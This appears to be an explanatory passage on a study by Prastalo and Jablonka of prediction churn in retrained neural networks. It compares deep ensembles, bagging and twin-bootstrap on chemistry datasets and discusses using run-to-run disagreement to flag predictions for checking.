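Prastalo and Jablonka compared two kinds of remedy. Parameter-side methods vary or average the weights but keep the training sample fixed. One of these, the deep ensemble, averages the predictions of five networks with different starting weights. Data-side methods also vary the sample. Bagging averages the predictions of networks trained on different samples. Their own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks on different samples, penalises disagreement between them and averages their predictions. The table shows the change in churn, in percentage points, on four of the datasets.

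| Dataset | Training examples | Deep ensemble of five | Bagging with five | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI (liver injury) | 304 | +0.2 | −8.4 | −2.7 |
| BACE (enzyme inhibitors) | 968 | −0.3 | −6.5 | −10.5 |
| MOF-thermal (stability of porous materials) | 1,251 | −4.6 | −10.5 | −14.1 |
| AMES (mutations) | 4,658 | −0.5 | −7.2 | −8.3 |

Two other parameter-side methods, dropout at prediction time and averaging the weights from one run, didn't reduce churn consistently either. Bagging with five networks reduced it by 40 to 54 per cent on every dataset, without losing accuracy. Twin-bootstrap needs less than half as much computation as bagging and reduced churn more on most datasets, but it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points.

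Ensembles worked well for Summers and Dinneen because every run used the same data, so averaging removed much of the variation. In this test, all five networks in an ensemble learn from the same sample, so averaging them doesn't remove the variation caused by that sample. The samples also differ more than those in many real updates. Each contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct training examples, and two samples share about 40 per cent of them. Adding a few hundred examples to a large dataset might cause much less churn.

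Twin-bootstrap's penalty also needs tuning. The penalty that suited the small chemistry networks lowered the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by 26 points. A much weaker penalty preserved accuracy and still reduced churn.

Retraining can also show which predictions need checking. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test items by how much two networks disagreed about them, which requires only one extra training run. The top 30 per cent of the ranking accounted for 48 to 83 per cent of class changes across ten runs. But this check can't find mistakes that every run repeats. If nearly every husky in the training data stands in snow, retrained networks may all call a husky on grass a wolf, and no class change would reveal the mistake.
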